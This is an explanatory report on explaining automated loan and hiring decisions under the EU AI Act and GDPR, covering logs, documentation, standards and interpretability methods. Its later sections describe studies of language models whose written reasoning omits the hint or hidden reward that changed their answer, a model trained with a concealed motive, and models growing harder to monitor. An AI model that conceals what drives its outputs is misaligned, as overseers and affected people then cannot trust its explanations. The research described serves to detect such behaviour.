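Asking people whether an explanation satisfied them is a poor way to find out whether it worked. In the ChatGPT experiment, participants rated how well each answer justified itself on a scale from 1 to 7. Without sources, explanations of right answers scored 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers scored 5.51. Explanations also made participants much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the AI was wrong, 65 percent wanted to ask one if they saw only the answer, compared with 28 percent if they also saw an explanation.

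If refused loan applicants react in the same way, a smooth explanation could reduce complaints without making any decision more accurate, and a bank could mistake the drop in complaints for success. Providing sources might help. If a loan was refused because of a missed payment, the source would be the record of that payment, with the date and the creditor's name. The applicant could check the record and discover, for example, that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name.

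### What the Austrian manual recommends

The Austrian project behind *Enlightenment 4.0* tried to work out what laypeople should receive under Article 86. It combined legal analysis with workshops for business and consumer organisations and produced one manual for companies and one for consumers. Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), the consumer manual, lists the main reasons and the person's data, the weight of each criterion, the consequences of the decision, roughly how the system works, and how much the AI and any human contributed. For the loan applicant, a reply along these lines might read:

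> We refused your loan because you have 300 points and we usually require 360. Software calculates the points from your income, time at your address and missed payments. Everyone starts with 300. You received 60 for your income of 30,000 euros and 20 for two years at your address, and lost 80 for one missed payment. An employee could have approved the loan anyway but considered your savings too low. She relied heavily on the score when deciding. The refusal does not affect your current account.

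This takes less than a minute to read, and the applicant can challenge almost every sentence. It also gives more than the "main elements" a bank may think it has to provide. The manual advises people to invoke the GDPR and Article 86 together, which makes it harder for a company to answer only the narrower question. It also recommends that companies reply within a month, free of charge, and send a short refusal notice if they believe the right doesn't apply.

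The manual's list leaves out what would have led to a different result. The letter could add that 8 years at her address would have brought her to 360 points, as long as it also said that an employee would still look at her savings.

### What people receive when they ask

Companies' actual replies have been much worse than this letter. In a 2024 study described by Hospes and colleagues, Wulf and Seizov sent 100 requests for information about automated processing to companies and organisations in Germany. Only 18 percent of the answers were specific and transparent enough. About a third just referred to the privacy policy. Including attachments, half the replies were longer than 1,260 words, and the longest had more than 19,000.

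An older study, done in ten European countries before the GDPR applied, found that information on automated decisions was missing or legally inadequate in 71 percent of cases. Both studies assessed only the replies, so they don't measure how many recipients later found an error or won a dispute. But someone who receives only a link to a privacy policy has nothing specific to dispute.

Wulf and Seizov surveyed 835 British consumers, and 56 percent didn't know whether a company had ever made an automated decision about them, so they would not know that they had anything to ask about. The sample was not representative, but the result supports the manual's advice that companies mention the right to an explanation in the refusal letter. About 44 percent wanted to know whether a company used an algorithm, how it worked and which of their data it processed. Another 15 percent wanted all of this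 and the computer code.

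## A hiring system's records: logs, technical documentation and standards

An employer can explain a rejection properly only if it still has a record of what its software did with the application. The AI Act's record-keeping duties, which will apply to hiring software from 2 December 2027, should preserve at least some of this information.

Suppose a software company sells a CV-ranking system to a freight company. A neural network scores each CV from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the job. Recruiters invite most applicants who score at least 70, and can also invite those who score lower. Annex III covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so the system is high-risk. The software company is the provider and the freight company is the deployer. In March 2028, a woman applies to be a transport planner, scores 64 and is rejected.

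### What the system must log

The logging duty is in Article 12. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that are relevant for:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which somebody has changed it so much that the original check of its conformity no longer covers it
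- the provider's monitoring of the system after the sale
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

Article 12 lists these purposes but does not expressly require the CV system's log to contain a score, a threshold or a recruiter's name. The provider could argue that error messages, version changes and weekly average scores are enough. That would be hard to defend for hiring software, because discrimination is a risk to a fundamental right, and without individual scores it is very difficult to tell whether the system puts a group at a disadvantage.

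The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance without their active involvement. Police might use it to compare faces in a railway station with a list of wanted people. The log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. If the police stop the wrong man, a court can find out which image and which list led to the mistake and which officers confirmed it. The log need not keep images of passers-by who matched nobody. This protects their privacy, but it means nobody can check later whether the system overlooked someone.

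This list is not a minimum for all high-risk systems. A CV-ranking system, for example, has no reference database to search. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company compliance page, wrongly presents the list as a general minimum.

### One log entry

A careful provider and a careful employer might together produce this entry for the rejected applicant:

```
event            scoring 0044172
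time             14 March 2028, 09:12:07
system version   4.2.1
training run     2027-311
job              transport planner, ref. 0311
input            CV 88213, fingerprint 9f3c...e1
extracted text   T-88213
score            64
threshold        70
recommendation   do not invite
reviewer         recruiter 017
record opened    14 March 2028, 15:40:10
record closed    14 March 2028, 15:40:16
final action     rejected
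```

The fingerprint is a short code that the software calculates from the CV file. Anyone who still has the file can recalculate the code, and a different result means it isn't the same file. A developer can use the training run to reconstruct how the model was made. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, describes giving each run a unique number for this purpose, and using identifiers to do the same for datasets.

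The last four lines are the hardest to get. Recruiters often record their decisions in the employer's personnel software, but Article 12 concerns the AI system's log. If the two programs aren't connected, the automatic record may end with the recommendation.

| Question | What the entry shows |
|---|---|
| Did software assess the application? | Yes, before a recruiter opened the record |
| Did the employer use a version that the provider had tested? | It used 4.2.1, which an authority can look up in the provider's file |
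| Did the software read the right CV? | The fingerprint settles this if the employer kept the CV |
| How far was she from the threshold? | 6 points |
| Did a person review the result? | Recruiter 017 had the record open for six seconds |
| Why did the CV get 64 points? | Nothing |
| Does the system disadvantage a group? | Nothing, unless somebody compares many entries |
| Was the rejection justified? | Nothing |

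Two different mistakes could have produced the 64. Perhaps her CV had two columns and the software failed to read the right-hand one, which listed her current job. Anyone who follows the reference to the extracted text will see that the job is missing, even if they know nothing about the neural network. Or perhaps the software read everything correctly and the network gave her a low score because of three years of parental leave. The extracted text would then look normal, and the log entry would not show the problem.

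To find out whether the leave mattered, an engineer could edit the CV to remove the gap and run version 4.2.1 on it again. If the score rises to 73, the gap lowered her score by 9 points and is probably why she wasn't invited. The log identifies the version and the input, but the engineer also needs the old model. If the provider has since moved to version 4.3 and deleted version 4.2.1, nobody can calculate a counterfactual or SHAP values for the decision in March. The Act's retention rules cover logs and documents but don't expressly require the provider to keep old models.

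### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act in full. Under Article 19, providers must keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty. Both are responsible only for logs under their control. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period.

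The documentation lasts much longer, because Article 18 requires the provider to keep it available to authorities for ten years after the system comes onto the market. An authority that opens an investigation in 2030 could read how the provider built and tested version 4.2.1, but the log entry about this applicant may have been deleted in September 2028.

The applicant has the same problem if she waits. Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so she may ask in October and learn that the employer has deleted the record. Employers have a legitimate reason to delete early, since the GDPR doesn't let them keep personal data longer than they need it. Many will probably treat the six-month minimum as the normal period.

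The European Committee for Standardization's draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, may lengthen the time that logs must be kept. If a system can cause irreversible harm, the draft requires logs to be kept long enough for somebody to identify the harm and attribute it. Losing a job to another applicant is arguably irreversible, and the draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even if the person is unaware of it. That favours longer retention for hiring software, since many applicants never suspect that a program screened them out. But the provider makes the assessment, and it could argue that a rejected applicant can apply for other jobs.

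### The provider's file

A log covers what the system did, while the technical documentation covers how the provider made it. Under Article 11, the provider must write this file before the system comes onto the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. For the CV system, the most relevant are:

- the general logic of the system, the main design choices with the reasons for them, and what the system optimises for
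- where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the tests, including measures of possible discriminatory effects, with dated and signed reports
- the human oversight the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its output
- the relevant changes the provider has made over the system's lifetime.

The description of what the system optimises for can explain more than any log. Suppose the file states that the network learned to predict whom recruiters at 40 companies had invited to interviews between 2015 and 2025. The score then measures how closely an applicant resembles the people those recruiters preferred, not how well she would plan transport. If the recruiters tended to pass over people with career breaks, the network has probably learned to do the same. An authority could suspect this after reading one paragraph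 of the file, and then check the data for it.

The applicant will not see that paragraph, because the provider keeps the file for authorities. The freight company has no general right to see the file either and depends on the instructions for use under Article 13. Small providers can keep a simpler file. According to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026), the July amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of small and medium-sized firms.

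### What an authority can demand

Article 21 requires the provider to hand over documents and the logs it controls when an authority makes a reasoned request. Article 74 goes further and gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the datasets used for training, validation and testing, through a remote connection where appropriate. These authorities are the national bodies that check products on the market, though the Commission's AI Office acts as the authority for some systems built on the same company's general-purpose model.

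Authorities can demand the CV system's source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. They must also first have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

This order hinders the authority less than it seems to, because an authority can learn little from a neural network's code about which parts of a CV matter. The code is more useful for finding rules that a programmer wrote around the network, such as one that subtracts 10 points from any CV without a home address. The Act doesn't define "source code", so it is unclear whether the term includes the learned weights, which an authority would need to run the model without the provider's help.

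The authority must treat everything it receives as confidential. The applicant may learn that the authority found a breach, but she won't get the code or the training data.

### Records against explanations

Some researchers would put much more effort into records and tests of this kind than into explaining single outputs. Söderlund considers transparency towards oversight bodies the crucial kind, and Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to ignore a company's explanations and test the model. In medicine, Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) recommended thorough validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They objected that explanation methods leave humans to decide what an explanation means (quoted in Günther and colleagues).

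The CV system shows how strong this view can be. Suppose the authority gets six months of the freight company's logs, covering 2,000 applicants. It uses the references in the logs to find the CVs, then sorts them by whether they show a career break of more than a year.

| | Applicants | Reached 70 points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long break | 1,600 | 480 | 30% |
| Long break | 400 | 60 | 15% |

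The difference alone doesn't prove that the breaks caused the low scores, because people with breaks may also have less experience. So the authority edits the 400 CVs, moving the dates of the earlier jobs forward to close the gap. This leaves the amount of experience unchanged. The system then scores the CVs again. If 110 now reach the threshold instead of 60, the share rises from 15 to 27.5 percent. The break then accounts for most of the difference, and at least 50 people missed the threshold because of it.

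No explanation of one score could have established this. The authority also didn't have to trust any explanation method, since it compared only the system's own outputs. To compare some groups, it would need sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, that the CVs don't contain. The law firm COBALT notes that the new Article 4a allows companies to use such data to detect bias in any AI system, under strict conditions.

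The reply is that a rejected applicant can't do any of this. If she has only the log entry, she knows only that she got 64 points and needed 70. She can't point out a mistake to the employer, because she doesn't know whether she lost points for an unread column, her parental leave or too little experience. The Court of Justice recognised a right to an explanation under the GDPR for much the same reason. An audit may also come years later or never, and a finding about 400 people doesn't by itself get any of them an interview.

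The AI Act doesn't entitle her to the log, but the GDPR gives her access to her personal data, which should include the score. The recruiter's identity is harder to get. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), a 2023 case about a bank's log of who had looked at a customer's data, the Court of Justice held that the customer could learn when and why employees had looked at it. He could get their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and the court had to take the employees' rights into account.

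So records suit the authority and explanations suit the applicant, but the two depend on each other more than it seems from the dispute. To calculate a faithful explanation months later, the employer needs the version of the system and the input that were used at the time. Logs can also help an applicant prove that a score was decisive, as several SCHUFA claimants had to do. If recruiter 017 confirmed 990 of the last 1,000 recommendations not to invite somebody, and usually had the record open for about six seconds, the employer will struggle to argue that the recruiter made her own decisions. The applicant could then rely on the GDPR to ask how the system arrived at the score.

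However, ordinary logs contain little about what the recruiter did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors are not enough to satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, delegation and the way people exercise oversight, and proposes a minimum record of the interaction itself. For the CV system, this record might include whether the recruiter saw the score before the CV, whether she opened the CV, and why she agreed.

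The argument is convincing for the order of events and the opening of the CV, which software can record automatically. Written reasons are less reliable, because a recruiter reviewing 200 applications will soon paste the same sentence into every field. Detailed records of the recruiter's work are also a form of employee surveillance, and works councils may well object.

### How standards would settle what is enough

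Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate" to the system's purpose, which gives programmers little guidance. Harmonised standards should make the requirement concrete. According to the European Commission's request for these standards, once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, systems that follow the standard are presumed to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that it covers. Providers may choose another solution, but then they have to demonstrate that it is good enough.

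CEN's draft doesn't prescribe one log format for every system. It requires the provider to identify hazardous situations, assess whether their harm would be irreversible, among other things, and derive the necessary level of traceability from that. The events to log fall into groups that follow Article 12. For the CV system, they might include:

| Group in the draft | Possible event |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situations | The software extracts almost no text from a CV |
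| Potential substantial modification | The employer starts using the score for promotions |
| Post-market monitoring | After an update, far fewer applicants reach 70 |
| Support for the deployer's monitoring | A recruiter overrules a recommendation |

Under the draft, an event can also be an expected change that doesn't happen. The log could therefore also show that a recruiter never opened the record before the rejection went out.

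The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if the provider or an authority can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is much narrower than reconstructing which data, version, settings and people led to one output. Under this definition alone, the provider could leave the recruiter and the final action out of the sample entry. The definition does not mention the applicant or the reasons for her score. It is a defensible reading of Article 12, which concerns how the system functions, but an employer whose supplier logs only this much may have too little information to explain a decision under Article 86.

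The drafts are late. CEN writes them with CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), still referred to a single draft for logging, transparency and human oversight. Each of these subjects now has its own draft, and none is finished.

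| Document | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted in July 2026, in the Official Journal since 14 October |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Open to national standards bodies' comments from 28 May 2026, publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft published, German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
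| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, worldwide | Final draft by June 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the quality management standard as the first to support the Act. The standard covers how a provider organises its work but not what a CV system's log must contain. Digital Policy Alert gives the dates for its adoption and its reference in the Official Journal. The entry for the transparency draft follows a list by Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, and the German comment period comes from DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

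The quality standard took about three months to reach the Official Journal after adoption. If CEN publishes the logging standard on schedule and it takes as long to reach the Journal, the presumption will be available from about 1 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. Providers will have to design their logs well before that, so most will probably work from the draft, which may still change.

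Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, write the technical specification for AI logging, and that the European standard builds on it and links it to the Act. ILNAS's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a factsheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists similar ISO/IEC projects for a taxonomy of transparency and guidance on human oversight.

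Standards cover explanations less thoroughly than logging. ISO and IEC's 2025 technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, describes approaches that suit different audiences, but following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists record-keeping, human oversight, and transparency and information for users among the areas for which the Commission requested standards, but not explanations for affected people. Article 86 is also outside the range of Articles 9 to 15. Even when all the standards are ready, an employer with detailed guidance on logging will still have no standard that settles what to tell the woman with 64 points.

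The public can't easily follow how the committee reaches its decisions. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission told a complainant that the committee shares its minutes and list of participants only among its members, for reasons of data protection and copyright. The Ombudsman asked whether the Commission would write its own specifications if the standards turned out to be deficient. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the process more open. Openness matters more here than for most technical standards, because the committee is in effect deciding how much evidence will exist when somebody complains of discrimination.

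### Marking AI-generated content

Tracing can also mean finding out whether a text, image, recording or video came from an AI system. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to add a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark or metadata, to their systems' output. If the freight company had a chatbot write its rejection letter, the mark could reveal that, but it would not identify the CV-ranking system behind the decision. Kowalski reports that providers can use one technique or combine several, and that people who encounter the content must have access to a way to detect the mark. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, lets providers demonstrate compliance, and the Commission adopted guidelines on 20 July. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December to those already on the market. According to COBALT, providers don't have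 to mark content that was in circulation before August, though the Commission recommends doing so where technically feasible.

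## Language models that state their own reasons

Suppose the software company replaces its scoring network with a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The model reads the job advertisement, the employer's instructions and the whole CV. It gives the woman who applied as a transport planner 64 points out of 100 and adds, "Solid logistics background, but little recent experience with route-planning software." The old network produced only the 64. The added sentence is more text from the same model, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model arrived at the score, even though it looks like the explanation the employer owes her.

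### Why the methods for credit scores fit badly

SHAP explains a credit score by swapping the applicant's values for those of other people. This works because every loan file includes values that can be swapped, such as income. The text of a CV has no matching fields, so the 212th word may be "never" in one CV and "Hamburg" in the next. Developers can delete words instead, but deleting "never" from "never missed a delivery deadline" turns praise into a serious fault, and deleting "missed" leaves "never a delivery deadline". The explanation would then depend on how the model grades sentences that no applicant would write.

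A 600-word CV has 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of words to delete, a number with 181 digits, so the software can try only a tiny sample. Treating each section as one input makes the calculation manageable. But the applicant can't tell from "work history: −9 points" whether an old job or her three years of parental leave lowered her score.

Long outputs cause a different problem, because attribution methods explain a number. A language model calculates a probability for each word it might write next, so the software could explain every word separately. For a 150-word assessment of a 600-word CV, that would produce 90,000 contributions, each from one CV word to one assessment word, and none would concern the meaning of the whole assessment.

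The worst problem is probably that language models have no fixed list of features. SCHUFA's new score can depend only on its twelve criteria, but a language model's grade might depend on the career break, the applicant's first name, her hobbies or the layout of the page, and nobody can list all the possibilities in advance.

Counterfactuals still work reasonably well. The employer can remove the gap from the CV, run the model again and compare the grades. However, language models usually choose among likely words partly at random, so the same CV may get 64 points now and 71 a minute later, and the employer has to repeat the test. Suppose the original CV reaches the threshold of 70 in 6 of 20 runs and the edited one in 14 of 20. If the gap made no difference, chance would produce a difference at least this large only about 3 times in 100.

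But such a test covers only the factor somebody thought to check. If the applicant's first name lowered her grade, closing the gap won't reveal it. The model's own explanation would be very useful here if it reliably included whatever influenced the grade.

### Hiding a hint in the question

Many current models write a chain of thought, a text that works through the problem, before they give an answer. Researchers check this text by adding something to the question that they know can change the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes the procedure:

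1. Put a question to the model and record its answer and its reasoning.
2. Put the same question again with a hint that points to a particular answer.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the answer changes and the new answer is the one in the hint.
4. In those cases, check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

For example, a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. Researchers then add to the question that a professor favours C, and the model answers C. If the new reasoning supports C on its merits and never mentions the professor, it leaves out what changed the answer.

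The experiment used 498 questions, 12 models and six types of hint. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each type of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs (498 × 12 × 7). The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 hinted runs, or about 29 percent.

The procedure requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but it has two limitations. If a model's answers vary from run to run, a few will switch to the hinted answer by chance. If the model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway, the test can't detect whether the hint made it more confident.

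Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known early figures in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of cases, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now long out of date.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined models' reasoning separately from the answers users see. It covered 10,506 influenced cases from 12 models that anyone can download.

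| Where the text mentions the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in almost 88 percent of cases, but the visible answer mentioned it in only about 33 percent. For some combinations of model and hint type, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer left it out in more than 90 percent of cases. The reasoning mentioned the hint far more often than in 2025, although the models and methods differ too much to tell how much of the rise is real progress. The sentence about route-planning software is part of the answer, so an employer who has only that sentence has the less reliable of the two texts.

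*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports more discouraging results. In more than 9,000 cases with 11 models, the models almost never mentioned the hints on their own, though they acknowledged them when asked directly. When the researchers required them to report hints, the models also reported some that didn't exist.

This makes it risky for an employer to ask the model, "Did the career break lower the grade?" Suppose the break lowered the grades of 100 out of 1,000 applicants. If the model answers yes for 90 of these 100 and for 270 of the other 900, only a quarter of its 360 yes answers are right. A real employer would need to know how often the model wrongly answers yes and how often it wrongly answers no before passing such an answer on to anyone.

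### Is written reasoning an explanation?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, because a model can reach a result without writing down the steps, and the steps it does write down may not be the ones that produced the result. The paper also warns that the text gives an impression of transparency. This fits the ChatGPT experiment described earlier, where people found explanations of wrong answers as convincing as explanations of right ones.

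*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. An explanation can leave out the hint and still describe other steps the model used. When the models were allowed to write more, they mentioned the hint more often, in up to 90 percent of cases in some settings. The paper recommends adding two other kinds of test.

In one kind of test, a tester changes the model's written reasoning and observes the effect. Suppose the model writes "six years of route planning" before giving a grade. The tester changes "six" to "one" and lets the model continue. If the grade drops sharply, the model was using that statement. If the grade stays the same, the statement probably didn't affect it.

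The other, causal mediation, measures how much of an influence passes through the text. Suppose the CV gets 64 points with the career break and 73 without it. The tester then gives the model the CV with the break, but makes it continue from the reasoning it wrote for the CV without the break. If the grade is now 70, the break still lowers it by 3 points even though the reasoning doesn't reflect the break. So 6 points of the 9-point difference passed through the text and 3 bypassed it.

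The reply is convincing for someone who monitors a model for trouble, because incomplete evidence is much better than none. It is less convincing for the rejected applicant, because the hint experiments are designed so that the missing item is the one that changed the answer. The Court of Justice requires companies to explain the principles "actually applied", and an explanation that omits the deciding factor would hardly meet that standard, even if the rest is accurate.

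Written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are already weakening. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers have observed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

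### Tracing an answer through the model

If the text can't be trusted, researchers can look at the model's calculations. The model represents each word or piece of a word in a CV as long lists of numbers, called activations. Everything that influences the grade has to pass through them, but nobody can read them directly.

An attribution graph traces how activations led to one output. A sparse autoencoder first breaks the activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The method then uses gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affected the output. This is feature attribution applied to features inside the model instead of words in the CV.

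In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, for example, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic question with the answer 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The graph showed that a feature for "ends in 91" had been active since the model read the question, and that it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result. The model had worked out the answer before it called the tool and relied on that answer. A user who read only the reply would naturally have assumed that the number came from the tool.

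*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that such graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A trained researcher also has to interpret each graph, and an employer can't offer that to every rejected applicant.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own method produces ordinary sentences. It starts with three copies of the same language model. The first is the model they want to understand. The second, the verbalizer, receives a single activation from the first and writes a text. The third, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from this text alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the prediction is close to the original activation.

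They measure the match as

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one and h̄ is the average of all activations. ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt lists of numbers. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The copies scored between 0.3 and 0.4 after initial training on summaries, and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

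A text that allows somebody to rebuild the numbers must contain much of the information in them, though some of its sentences may still be false. The two copies could even have developed a private code that carried the information through odd word choices. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

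The texts contain many false statements, and more training didn't make them less common. For example, when the model read a passage about Korean historical records, the text named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. General themes were right more often than details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring words were more reliable than isolated ones. Readers can check a statement about the passage against the passage itself, but they have nothing comparable for checking a statement about the model's reasoning.

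The researchers therefore tested some statements by changing them. In one experiment, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's request) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward, although the texts from its activations did. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in these texts, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. This made the model give odd numbers much more often, which is good evidence that the reward described in the texts was the real cause of the even answers, although the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt. In another experiment, similar edits meant to change the rhyme in a poem worked only about half the time.

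The method is most useful for suggesting what to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The method's texts referred to that language well before the model wrote in it, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. It is hard to think of a counterfactual test that would have led them to this data.

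A similar search could help with hiring software. The texts can reveal traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the model has inferred from context. If the texts repeatedly described an applicant as a mother although her CV never mentioned children, the provider would have a good reason to test whether that inference affects grades. The texts alone wouldn't show that it does, since a model can represent a fact without using it.

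Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an audit of a model trained to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor using the new method found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 percent using other tools. At 13 percent per attempt, ten independent attempts would have about a 75 percent chance of finding the motive at least once, but someone would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

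Another limit is the amount of text the verbalizer has to generate. It writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation it reads. If the CV, the advertisement and the instructions come to 2,000 tokens, reading an activation at every token would produce a million tokens of text to explain one grade. An examiner would have to pick a few places to look and could miss the important one.

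### Asking questions about activations

An employer with a precise question, such as whether the model had inferred the applicant's age, might prefer to ask an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that these oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests.

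Their answers should be treated with caution. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 percent. The oracles also made up answers with great confidence. Because the question itself supplies a cue, an oracle asked about age can give a plausible answer about age even if the activations contain nothing relevant.

An oracle's stated confidence doesn't solve this. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that some oracles' stated confidence doesn't reflect the uncertainty in their activations. A "no" can also be wrong. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that further training can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts, even when the information is present in the activations. If ethnic origin were one of these concepts, an employer could receive a falsely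 reassuring answer about it.

Many employers couldn't use these methods because they require access to the model's activations, and a company that rents a commercial model over the internet usually gets only the text. Anthropic has released code and trained versions of the method for several downloadable models, so a provider that builds on one of those models could try it.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

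Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of a network's mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

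One reason for the change is that written reasoning now covers less of how models solve problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that, if solved, would make advanced AI safer, with experiments to measure progress.

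Cammarata is more optimistic about full understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. From a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of the units have one main job and that 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He offers this as a working hypothesis, and the share depends on what counts as one job.

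If he is right, tracing a grade through a model will become much easier. But thousands of well-understood neurons may contribute to the applicant's 64 points, and somebody will still have to decide which of them to mention in the letter to her, just as a bank that uses hundreds of inputs has to choose which reasons to put on its notice.

### What the employer can truthfully tell the applicant

The employer can already make several true statements about the grade, but they need different amounts of evidence.

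| Statement | What the employer needs first |
|---|---|
| "A language model gave your CV 64 points. We usually invite people with 70." | The log |
| "It read your CV, the advertisement and our instructions, which we attach." | The log and a copy of the instructions |
| "It wrote that you have little recent experience with route-planning software." | The stored output |
| "You got 64 points because you lack this experience." | Tests in which adding the experience raises the grade |
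| "Your career break did not lower your grade." | Many tests in which closing the gap makes no difference |
| "A recruiter rejected you because you lack this experience." | A recruiter who read the CV and decided for that reason |

The third statement is true but can easily mislead, because most readers will take the quoted sentence as the cause. The employer should add that the model wrote it and that nobody has confirmed it. The sentence is still worth passing on because it can help the applicant spot a mistake. If she used route-planning software every day in her last job, she will see that the model overlooked or misread something.

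The statement about the career break needs more evidence than the one about experience, because it is a claim that something had no influence. With 20 runs of each version, the employer could easily miss a 10-percentage-point difference in how often the CV reaches 70, but it would almost certainly find that difference with 1,000 runs of each.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes up Edwards and Veale's (2017) point that even an accurate attribution is not a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object. By this standard, even a perfect attribution graph would not give the applicant a meaningful explanation. The results of a test with a closed gap would help her a great deal, and the employer can run that test without access to activations.

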